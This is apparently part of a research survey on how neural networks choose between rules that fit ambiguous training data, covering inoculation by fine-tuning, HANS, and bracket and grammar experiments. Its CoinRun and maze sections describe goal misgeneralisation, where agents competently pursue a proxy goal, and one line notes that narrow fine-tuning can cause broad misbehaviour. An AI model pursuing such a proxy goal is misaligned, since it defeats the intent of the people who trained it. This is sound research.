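A weighted average of the training tasks and ridge regression can give very different estimates, as an invented example with a single hidden number, w, shows. Suppose the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, and a prompt gives ten pairs, each with x = 1 and y = 2.2. The task w = 3 fits these pairs about nine million times better than w = 1, so the weighted average is 3.00. Ridge regression gives 2.15, which is close to the true value.

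With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the weighted average. They were close to optimal on new prompts from their training tasks, but did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. They used the information in each prompt almost perfectly, on the assumption that every prompt comes from one of the M training tasks, which is consistent with all the training data. The poor scores on new tasks are therefore not enough to conclude that the networks learned nothing general. By the definitions used here, this behaviour is closer to misgeneralisation than to shallow pattern matching, even though the networks must have stored their training tasks in some form.

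Above 64 tasks, the networks gradually moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then held the number of tasks fixed and increased the number of prompts. More prompts made the predictions less like ridge regression when there were about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, and more like it when there were 32,768 or more. The threshold is therefore between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and below it more prompts make performance on new tasks worse. Above it, the networks kept improving on new tasks but lost some accuracy on the training tasks, where the weighted average would have done better.

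When the researchers trained a smaller version for two million steps, four times as long as before, its threshold stayed in the same place. This suggests that too little training wasn't what kept the networks above the threshold from learning all their tasks. The networks also beat a weighted average that used blurred tasks, even with the amount of blurring that worked best, which is evidence against the possibility that they had stored a blurred version of too many tasks.

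Below the threshold, the smaller networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. If training stopped early, a network could therefore appear to have learned the general method. Testing a network by adding more data has a similar weakness, because the same addition can push it towards either method, depending on how many tasks the data already cover.

The threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for the smaller network, and roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of w. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, although in Varma and colleagues' experiments the strength of weight decay made no difference to the critical size. So there is little reason to expect either figure to apply to other problems. Raventós and colleagues also acknowledge that it's unclear what would count as a separate task in ordinary text.

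### Copied sentences and the rule for questions

In both of those experiments, the alternative to the general method depended on particular training examples or tasks. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, instead studied networks that could learn either of two general rules. The networks had to turn statements into questions, so "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" One rule moves the first auxiliary verb ("does" or "do" here) to the front. The intended rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires some sensitivity to the sentence's structure.

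Both rules give the correct question for every statement the networks had to transform in training. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first-auxiliary rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The researchers kept such sentences for the test. A network that follows the intended rule should score 100% on them, and one that follows the first-auxiliary rule should score 0%.

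The training set also included statements that the network only had to copy. Some were centre-embedded, with a clause such as "who doesn't sing" interrupting the main clause. Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end. The researchers varied these statements and trained 50 networks on each version of the training set, using different random seeds (the numbers that fix a network's starting parameters and the order of its data). All the networks scored 100% on in-distribution questions, but their results on the test sentences depended heavily on which statements they had been trained to copy.

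| Copied statements in training | Results on the test sentences |
|---|---|
| All right-branching | About 25%, which is chance |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | 0%, so the networks follow the first-auxiliary rule |
| A more even mixture | Many unstable runs, with the stable ones at 0% or 100% |
| All centre-embedded | A strong preference for the intended rule |

Copying a statement doesn't show how to turn it into a question, so by the definition used here the copied statements are not disambiguating examples, and the training set is equally ambiguous in every row of the table. Yet the copied statements largely determined which rule the network learned. Qin and colleagues suggest that to predict the words of a centre-embedded sentence, a network must connect a verb to its subject across the interrupting clause, and that a tree-like representation is an efficient way to do this.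 Once the network has that representation, it can also use it for questions. If so, a network's design doesn't fix its inductive bias, because training on one task can change which rule it learns for another.

They found something similar with verb agreement, where the networks changed past-tense sentences into the present. Every training sentence was ambiguous, fitting both the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule, and the total number of sentences stayed the same. When only 5% were centre-embedded, most networks scored below chance on right-branching test sentences with mismatched nouns, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here". As the share rose to 50%, most networks followed the subject rule. Ambiguous sentences didn't favour either rule for the ideal learner described earlier, but they did for these networks, so networks can learn different rules from two datasets with the same number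 of ambiguous examples.

### Variety and unstable training

In the second row of the table, a few centre-embedded statements, which ought to encourage the intended rule, instead turned networks with no rule into consistent followers of the wrong one. Qin and colleagues think this is because the statements add syntactic variety. They tested this by changing the number of distinct sentence structures among the copied statements while keeping the number of statements the same.

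When all the copied statements were centre-embedded and had fewer than five structures, training was stable but the networks didn't settle on either rule. With 5 to 20 structures, training became unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the intended rule. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 99% right-branching statements, varying only the structures of the centre-embedded 1%. The progression was the same, except that the networks with the most varied data learned the first-auxiliary rule. In these experiments, networks followed a general rule only when the data was varied enough, and the rule they learned depended on the balance of sentence types.

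Qin and colleagues also found a pattern in the errors of networks trained on little variety. They trained some networks on copied statements that all had the same structure, then counted the edits needed to turn that structure into the structure of each test sentence. The networks applied the intended rule when the structures were the same or similar, and fell to chance when they were very different. With five structures in training, accuracy no longer depended on this distance. Shallow pattern matching would be expected to make accuracy decline gradually with distance from the training examples, and a single wrong rule wouldn't produce this decline.

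Mixed data could also make the results hard to interpret. In some runs, accuracy on the test sentences swung throughout training, while in-distribution accuracy stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues measured the swings by averaging the size of the change in accuracy every 2,000 steps, and interpret them as competition between the two rules. Runs with small changes all ended at 0% or 100%. A researcher who tested an unstable network at only one point in training might find 50% accuracy and conclude that the network was matching fragments, when a few thousand steps earlier it had mostly followed a rule.

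These sentences come from a simple artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 72 word-like units. Qin and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to larger models. Models pretrained on ordinary text also start such tasks with existing preferences.

### The same data and different rules

Chance can decide the rule even when training looks uneventful. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Write o(j) and c(j) for the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string with n symbols. Two rules fit the training data:

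- Equal-count accepts a string if o(n) = c(n).
- Nested also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

Each of the million training strings satisfied both the equal-count rule and the nested rule, like "(())", or neither, like "(((". The researchers tested the networks on 1,000 strings that satisfied only the equal-count rule. One such string is "())(()", which has three brackets of each type, but its third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened.

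The 18 designs differed in the number of layers, the number of attention heads (components that control how much each position draws on the others) and the strength of weight decay. The researchers trained each design 15 times, using five random starting points and three orderings of the same training strings. Every network scored at least 99% on in-distribution strings. On the test strings, most networks fell into distinct groups, one following the equal-count rule and another following the nested rule. Networks with one layer never learned the nested rule. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on their other settings and the random seed.

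A single model gives researchers limited evidence about inductive bias, because a difference between two models may come from their starting weights rather than their design. To show that a design favours a rule, researchers need to train it several times from different starting weights. Developers seldom do this with large language models because each training run is expensive.

A third group fits the usual definition of misgeneralisation poorly. Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay accepted a test string whenever its first symbol was an opening bracket. This rule fits the training data poorly, because it accepts half of the strings it should reject. It would score about 75% on in-distribution strings, where the networks scored at least 99%. They must have used something more accurate on those strings and relied on the first symbol elsewhere. Li and colleagues suggest that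 the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they trained on. Their finding that other one-layer networks without weight decay often went through a phase with the same test accuracy before settling on equal-count partly supports this. A consistent error on new inputs therefore may not reveal the rule that a model used on its training data.

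Li and colleagues could often predict a network's rule without showing it any test strings. They looked for attention heads that, on in-distribution strings, distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from other positions. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nested rule on the test strings. But these heads did not always produce the rule. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, some of these networks became worse at rejecting the test strings and others became better, depending on the type of head. Accuracy on in-distribution strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average. The method is promising when a test set is hard to build, although it relied on hundreds of comparable networks whose rules were already known.

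### Repeating a disc nine times

A network may also apply the intended rule only within the range of its training data. This is one of the main points in the dispute over Lake and Baroni's 2023 network, which learns small artificial languages. In each language, four made-up words stand for coloured discs and three others transform the words around them. One of these three might mean "repeat the previous disc three times". The prompt gives examples of the transforming words used with some colours, and the network has to apply them to a colour whose word it has seen only on its own.

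In all the training languages, these transformations produced between two and eight discs. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* reports that when the critics replaced "three times" with other numbers, the network could learn to repeat a disc between two and eight times. Its accuracy fell as the number rose, consistent with longer outputs being rarer in training. It couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times, or just once. It failed outside this range even when the correct answer was in the prompt and it only had to copy it.

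The critics also trained new versions of the model. One, trained equally often on every length from two to eight, struggled to generalise at all. Another, trained without the rules of length four, couldn't reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, although its training included shorter and longer outputs.

Difficulty with long outputs could explain the failure at length nine, but not the failures at one and four. A wrong rule could explain more of the failures. The rule "every transformation gives between two and eight discs" fits the original training data perfectly, and a network that followed it would fail at both one and nine. The network trained without length four would have to follow the rule "between two and eight, but never four". That rule also fits its training data, but it is hardly more than a list of the lengths in the training set. Misgeneralisation and dependence on particular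 training examples would then produce the same errors.

Other failures look more clearly like shallow pattern matching. The critics gave the original network 100 random queries that used the transformations Lake and Baroni had tested it on. It answered 51 of them correctly for every assignment of words to colours, 24 for only some assignments, and 25 for none. The choice of colour has no bearing on the rule, yet on one query they examined closely, the network was right 62% of the time when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

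In correspondence with the critics, Lake suggested shuffling the examples in the prompt, in case the network had trouble with a particular order. This raised accuracy on that query from 46% to 64% overall, and from 16% to 41% for yellow. If an alternative reading of the query also counts as correct, the overall figures are 70% and 86%. The original order therefore accounts for part of the failure, but order is also irrelevant to the rule, so the improvement is further evidence that the network depends on surface features.

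The disagreement is partly about what systematicity means. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and that a theory of the mind should explain why these abilities go together. The critics give the example of a language with only four sentences. A list of all four would give perfect behaviour without explaining why every speaker knows exactly those four. On this view, even a network that passed all the critics' tests wouldn't have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. If Lake and Baroni's result is read as a claim about behaviour alone, it depends partly on how people would do on the new variants. Lake and Baroni's human participants never attempted them, and the critics say only that they strongly suspect people would do better.

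## Adding a few examples that tell the rules apart

The experiments on small models changed the whole training set. With a larger model, adding to the original training takes less compute than starting again. Researchers take a model that fails on some kind of input, train it a little further on examples of that kind, and measure how much of the failure disappears. A model that learned the wrong rule from ambiguous data may learn the right one from only a few examples that tell the rules apart.

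The language models in these experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. The same problems in interpreting the scores would come up with any model.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, compared this kind of test to a vaccine. It needs an original dataset and a challenge set, which is a collection of inputs designed to make models fail. The procedure has four steps:

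1. Train the model on the original data, then measure its accuracy on test examples from both datasets. The difference is the performance gap.
2. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples, and stop when accuracy on held-out original data has not improved for five passes.
3. Measure accuracy on both sets of test examples again.
4. Repeat with larger doses, each of which includes the smaller ones.

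If the gap closes and accuracy on the original data does not fall, Liu and colleagues conclude that the original dataset lacked variety. If neither score changes, they attribute the failure to the model, which could not adapt even after seeing the new kind of input. If accuracy on the original data falls, the two datasets probably conflict. For instance, one may contain an accidental clue to the answer that the other lacks.

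Most of their challenge sets involved natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The researchers used two models trained on MNLI, a dataset of about 393,000 such pairs: ESIM, which reads the words in order, and the decomposable attention model, which ignores word order. They also tested models on reading comprehension, which requires finding the answer to a question in a passage.

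| Challenge set | What it does | Effect of the added examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 100 examples close over 90% of ESIM's gap |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 100 examples close over 90% of ESIM's gap |
| Spelling errors | Misspells a word | Little change |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | Little change |
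| Numerical reasoning | Asks about quantities | 100 examples (ESIM) or 750 (decomposable attention) close the gap, but accuracy on MNLI falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Adds a misleading sentence to the end of the passage | 400 examples close over 60% of the gap for one model, but its original score falls by 7% |

A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MNLI. Liu and colleagues infer that the word overlap and negation sets reveal easily repaired gaps in the training data, not an inability to understand meaning.

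However, a quick recovery doesn't show which rule the model now follows. After 100 examples that all end in "and false is not true", a model could recover either by no longer treating "not" as a sign of contradiction or just by learning to ignore that phrase.

The numerical set shows how this can go wrong. The researchers thought a model was unlikely to learn to reason about quantities from so few examples, so they checked the data and found that a simple program with three rules scored over 80%. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the answer "neutral". The models could therefore have closed the gap by learning a new shortcut.

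A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret. On the length set, ESIM's accuracy was only 2.5% lower than on the original data, so there was little lost accuracy to recover. And a model that doesn't change may have a strong bias towards the wrong rule, as the earlier calculation with starting odds showed.

### HANS and its three shortcuts

Liu and colleagues' test is more informative when the challenge set is built around specific candidate rules, so that each rule predicts a particular pattern of errors. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built one called HANS around three shortcuts that a model might learn from MNLI:

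- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". All the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, so a model could get this right by lexical overlap. But the same shortcut gives the wrong answer for the premise "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words and doesn't entail the hypothesis.

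MNLI contains few examples that would correct these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. For the subsequence rule the counts were 1,274 and 72, and for the constituent rule 1,004 and 58. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". These pairs are weaker evidence against the rule, because a model could label them correctly with another shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise has a negation.

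The researchers generated 30,000 test pairs from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text. All four were almost always right when the shortcut was right. When it was wrong, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would score 50%. Scores this far below chance suggest the models were consistently following a wrong rule. The rule is shallow, but the failure still fits the definition of misgeneralisation.

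BERT did better than the others on some sentence types. It scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. Yet earlier research had found that BERT was good at choosing verbs that agree with their subjects, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think BERT had the relevant information but that MNLI didn't make clear how to use it.

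To test this, they retrained all four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI. This is far more than Liu and colleagues' 100 examples, and the paper doesn't establish how many are needed. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS, except for the decomposable attention model, which still failed where the answer depends on word order. It has no access to word order, so no number of examples could have taught it the intended rule. Its accuracy on MNLI also fell from 72.4% to 66.0%, while BERT's rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

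### Did BERT learn the rule or the templates?

High scores on the same thirty templates could mean that the models had only memorised them. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some templates from the added data and tested the models on those. BERT did well on the withheld templates in which the premise begins with an adverb. It had apparently learned from other sentences to stop assuming that a premise implies every clause it contains, and to distinguish between words such as "certainly" and "probably".

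But when they left passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis out of the added data, BERT scored 0% on them. The added data still contained many passives that don't entail the hypothesis, so BERT had probably replaced its old shallow rule with another one, that a passive premise means the answer is no.

They also tested BERT on an outside dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is "more nasty" than another. Its sentences used a different vocabulary and a construction that HANS doesn't contain. The added examples greatly improved accuracy on short sentences and modestly improved it on long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

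Memorised templates don't easily explain BERT's improvement on unfamiliar vocabulary and constructions. But BERT still failed on passives, so it had not switched completely to the intended rule. It seems to have stopped using the shortcut for some kinds of sentence and kept it, or found a new one, for others.

### A hundred copies of BERT

These comparisons assume that the result before inoculation is stable. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, checked this by fine-tuning 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

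On new MNLI pairs, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. On HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, scores ranged from 0% to 66%. The copies were fairly consistent on the other main categories of HANS examples.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same copies, which found two groups. One used syntax with some success, while the other seemed to treat each sentence as an unordered collection of words. Sorting the copies by their scores on the lexical overlap pairs gave essentially the same groups as sorting them by whether their weights could be joined by a path along which the training error stays low. The groups had therefore learned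 different solutions, much like the networks in the previous section that learned different rules for brackets.

Comparing one run before adding data with one run after can therefore mislead when researchers retrain the model from scratch. If the subject and object score rose from 0% to 50%, the new random seed alone could explain the change. A rise to nearly 100% would be much harder to explain this way, because none of the 100 copies scored above 66%.

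### Counterexamples already in the data

An ordinary dataset may already contain a few examples that contradict a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen thought that such examples in MNLI were probably too rare to stop a model learning the shortcuts. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, however, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained models generalise from the few counterexamples in the training data. This explained why they do better than models trained from scratch when a shortcut fails, both in natural language inference and in recognising paraphrases. When counterexamples are scarce, pretrained models do as badly as models trained from scratch.

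Both claims can be true, since the counterexamples in MNLI may be too few to make BERT reliable but enough to give it an advantage. Tu and colleagues also found that training on suitable additional tasks at the same time improved results on the difficult examples without hurting in-distribution performance. Most of this gain came from the model generalising better from the counterexamples.

The number of examples that researchers add leaves out any in the original training data that already tell the rules apart. A model that changes its rule after 100 more may already have been trained on hundreds. Another model may need more than 100 only because its original dataset contained fewer of them.

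### How easily the model can extract each feature

The number of examples needed also depends on how easily the model can detect each feature. Lovering and colleagues found in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021) that two things predict how much a feature influences a model's decisions. One is extractability, which is how easily the feature can be recovered from the model's internal representations after pretraining. The other is the evidence for the feature in the fine-tuning data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on this work.

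Researchers often measure extractability by training a small classifier to detect the feature from those representations. The less data the classifier needs, the easier the feature is to extract. In the verb agreement example, the nearest noun might be easier to extract than the grammatical subject. Ambiguous sentences support both features equally, so the model relies on the easier one. Disambiguating sentences reduce the evidence for the nearest noun. The model should need more of these sentences to learn to use the subject instead if the nearest noun is much easier to extract.

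In the earlier calculation, one disambiguating sentence was enough to overturn starting odds of 50 to 1, and odds of a million to 1 would take four. Real networks usually need far more examples, but the starting odds may matter for them too. A model that follows the wrong rule perfectly consistently may still resist inoculation because the intended feature is hard for it to extract.

When the intended feature is easier, a model may not need any examples that tell the rules apart. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave two GPT-3 models, the original and one trained to follow instructions, prompts whose examples fitted more than one rule. When the rule could be either sentiment or a feature such as sentence length, both models generally used sentiment. With MNLI pairs, the original model tended to use lexical overlap, while the instruction-trained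 model tended to use entailment. The paper suggests that the instruction training may have included similar tasks. If so, as with Gopher, counting only the examples in the prompt would leave out some of the relevant data.

Extractability also depends on pretraining, and *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) repeats the inoculation test on models pretrained on different amounts of text. The 2023 paper on extractable features found the bias in reinforcement learning too.

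### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In reinforcement learning, researchers can see more directly whether a failing agent is still competent. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward for reaching a coin. They normally used 100,000 generated levels and 200 million steps of play. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

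"Run to the end" could mean moving right or going to the wall. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But a separate component of the agent, which estimated future reward, gave the highest value to being at the wall, so the two parts of the agent had learned different wrong rules.

The researchers then trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in 0% to 20% of the levels. Randomising its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher shares reduced it further. With 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels that tell the rules apart, many more than the 100 sentence pairs that Liu and colleagues used.

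The researchers counted agents that died or got stuck as capability failures, and agents that missed the coin but reached the end as cases of misgeneralisation. Because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident, they also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than expected from this baseline.

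Without such a baseline, the scores are easy to misread. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points better than a program that chose randomly among moves to the right. According to the paper, the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the difference. The agent's score alone might have suggested that it had partly learned to look for coins.

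### How different the added levels must be

The effect of changing some training levels depends on how clearly the changes separate the rules, as well as on the share of levels changed. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a repeat of the CoinRun experiment in which the coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level in training. The agent could then collect coins anywhere in the level, even though it had never seen one in the left or middle.

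Adding examples that tell the rules apart worked less well in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained some agents with cheese always in the top right corner of a maze, and others with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around that corner. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent that heads for the corner still ends up near the cheese when the region is small, so it loses little by following the wrong rule.

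*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also varies the share of levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy, and compares several training methods. It scores the agents on both goals, although they were never trained on the proxy. Agents that did badly on the intended goal still tended to do well on the proxy, which is evidence that they had kept their skills and were pursuing a different goal. Such evidence is harder to get from a language model that answers only "yes" or "no", because a wrong answer may come from competently following a different rule or from confusion.

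### Colour, shape and the random seed

Researchers can choose examples that tell the rules apart only if they have the right candidate rules in mind. In the maze experiment described earlier, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line, apparently choosing colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) re-examined this preference with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million episodes.

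They first found a flaw in the original test. The program shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. The agent might therefore have preferred the gem partly because it sometimes couldn't see the line. They built a simpler maze with new images to remove this difference, and the first agent they trained still preferred the gem.

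They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem. Most remained competent, so the agents differed in what they were trying to reach.

This can be explained by how computers store an image, as three grids of numbers called the red, green and blue channels. Yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. If it uses red, a yellow gem stands out and a green line doesn't, whereas if it uses green, both stand out and it may choose the line. The agents' apparent preference for colour or shape would then depend on an arbitrary choice of channel.

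The evidence mostly supports this. On a plain black background, where the lines differ only in the brightness of each colour channel, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. Their choice between the lines also predicted much of their preference between a red line and a yellow gem, with an R² of 0.56 (where 1 is perfect prediction), but something else must explain the rest. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape too.

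Researchers testing "colour" against "shape" would therefore have been comparing two rules that many of these agents didn't quite follow. They could also miss rare behaviour. In a further experiment with 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so a study that trained ten agents would almost certainly miss such a case. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may have been too simple for agents to learn anything meaningful about shape, and that more complex agents might behave differently.

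### Learning the quirks of the challenge set

The main objection to inoculation is that a model may learn the challenge set instead of the ability the set is meant to test. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) point out that a model can improve on one challenge set and remain vulnerable to another that tests the same ability with, for example, sentences of different complexity. They therefore control other properties of the examples and check whether the improvement holds when those properties change. The HANS templates left out of training served a similar purpose.

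In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) tested this objection on Adversarial SQuAD. That dataset puts a misleading sentence at the end of every passage, so Liu and colleagues suspected that models had only learned to ignore the end. Chen and Tanrikulu shuffled the sentences in each passage to remove this clue, and also tested the models on TriviaQA, a separate collection of trivia questions.

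They compared choosing examples at random with what they call cartographic inoculation, which picks the examples whose scores varied most during an earlier round of training. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted one.

| Added examples | Original SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled version | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 63.6 | 61.6 | 42.4 |
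| 700 chosen at random | 76.4 | 74.6 | 67.0 | 40.5 |
| 500 with the most variable scores | 75.8 | 76.9 | 68.2 | 39.6 |

Both methods improved results on the shuffled version about half as much as on Adversarial SQuAD. The models had apparently learned something that didn't depend on the sentence's position, but position may account for much of the remaining improvement. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by almost three points, although Chen and Tanrikulu say their method keeps the model's ability to generalise.

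Even the improvement on shuffled passages may be inflated. The paper doesn't describe setting aside part of the challenge set for testing, and the shuffled version contains the same questions, so some of the gain could come from the model having already seen them in fine-tuning.

Tests on unrelated data such as TriviaQA also matter because a few examples can change more than researchers intended, and narrow fine-tuning of large models sometimes produces broad misbehaviour. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021), inoculation made the model much worse even at its original task. The model, based on the pretrained model RoBERTa, judged whether a statement followed from a table of facts, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers edited statements to change the correct answer, for instance by moving an album's release from the end of the year to the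 start.

After the model trained on 100 edited examples, its accuracy on altered statements about the training tables rose from 53.9% to 79.3%. On altered statements from the test set, it rose only from 51.5% to 57.9%, and using 300 examples didn't help further. Most of the gain therefore seems specific to material the model had trained on.

Meanwhile, accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 74.9% to 67.4%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that inoculation doesn't overcome the model's weaknesses. But their edited examples never had "neutral" as the answer, and on a sample of original test statements without neutral cases, accuracy fell by less than one point. Much of the overall loss may therefore come from the model learning to avoid that answer. Liu and colleagues had warned that if the added examples favour some answers, a model can score better on them just by giving those answers more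 often.

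## Varying the amount of pretraining

The number of added examples a model needs before it changes its rule depends partly on its pretraining. Comparing two finished models rarely shows how pretraining affects this number, because the models usually also differ in training text, design and amount of computation. Some researchers have therefore pretrained families of models on increasing amounts of text, then fine-tuned every member on the same data. Most of these models date from 2019 to 2023 and are tiny compared with current ones, so their scores are now only of historical interest. The main lasting lesson from this work is that it is surprisingly hard to change the amount of pretraining without changing anything else.

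### Twenty ambiguous tasks

*Learning Which Features Matter* introduces a test called the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). The model has to sort sentences into two classes, and the fine-tuning labels fit two rules equally well, one based on a linguistic feature and the other on a surface feature.

The four linguistic features are an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, a main verb ending in "-ing", and a construction found in "Sue is eager to sleep" but not in "Sue is likely to sleep". The five surface features are whether the sentence begins with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a certain length, and is capitalised like a title. Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives 20 ambiguous tasks.

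In a simplified example, "Cats who eat the mice are purring" is labelled positive during fine-tuning and "Cats who are eating mice purr" is labelled negative. The label could depend on whether the main verb ends in "-ing" or on whether the sentence contains "the". The two rules give different labels for "Cats who eat mice are purring", because its main verb ends in "-ing" but it has no "the".

The researchers wrote the test sentences from templates that weren't used in training, so a model couldn't succeed by recognising familiar ones. They also made ambiguous sentences from the new templates, which help to separate the two explanations for a model's errors. If a model fails on these, it can't apply any rule to the new templates. If it labels them correctly but gets the disambiguating sentences wrong, it has carried the surface rule over to the new templates, which is misgeneralisation even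 though the rule is shallow.

Nine control tasks, one for each feature, have no ambiguity. They test whether a model can learn to use the feature at all.

The researchers pretrained 12 models from scratch using RoBERTa's design, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The text came from Wikipedia and books on the self-publishing site Smashwords. They added the public RoBERTa-base model, whose pretraining text they estimated at 30 billion words. They fine-tuned these 13 models 3,471 times in all.

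### The linguistic bias score

They scored each run by how well its answers on the disambiguating sentences matched the linguistic rule. The linguistic bias score is a standard measure of agreement, the Matthews correlation:

LBS = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN are the numbers of sentences that the model puts in the positive and negative classes in agreement with the linguistic rule. FP and FN are the numbers it puts in those classes contrary to the rule. The score runs from −1, when the model always follows the surface rule, to 1, when it always follows the linguistic one. If the classes are the same size and the model makes the same number of errors in each, the formula reduces to twice the accuracy minus 1, so 90% accuracy gives 0.8 and 10% gives −0.8.

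Scores near 1 or −1 are easy to interpret, but a score near zero could come from a model that guesses, one that follows the linguistic rule on half the sentences and the surface rule on the rest, or one that follows some other rule the researchers hadn't thought of. Averages over many runs can also mislead, because if half the runs score 1 and half score −1, the average is zero. The paper therefore plots the whole spread of scores.

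A score of −1 means only that a model's inductive bias differs from the one the researchers wanted. It doesn't mean that the model learned badly, since both rules fit the fine-tuning data.

### Learning a feature before preferring it

Most models did almost perfectly on most of the control tasks, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on the tasks on adjectives and on the "eager to sleep" construction. The researchers left out any ambiguous task that used a feature on which the model had scored below 0.7 in the control, so that they wouldn't mistake inability for preference.

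Although 100 million words of pretraining were enough for models to pass the controls, every model pretrained on 1 billion words or less preferred the surface rule overall on the ambiguous tasks. Only RoBERTa-base showed a regular preference for the linguistic rule, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time.

The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples (10, 30 or 100 sentences) with disambiguating ones, which is a form of inoculation.

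| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating examples at which the linguistic rule takes over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The change is still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Already partway through the change at 0% |

If one model changed its rule after 10 examples and another after 100, the controls make it less likely that the slower model was matching fragments, since it could use the linguistic feature when nothing competed with it. Without the controls, researchers might conclude from the difference in examples that it was matching fragments.

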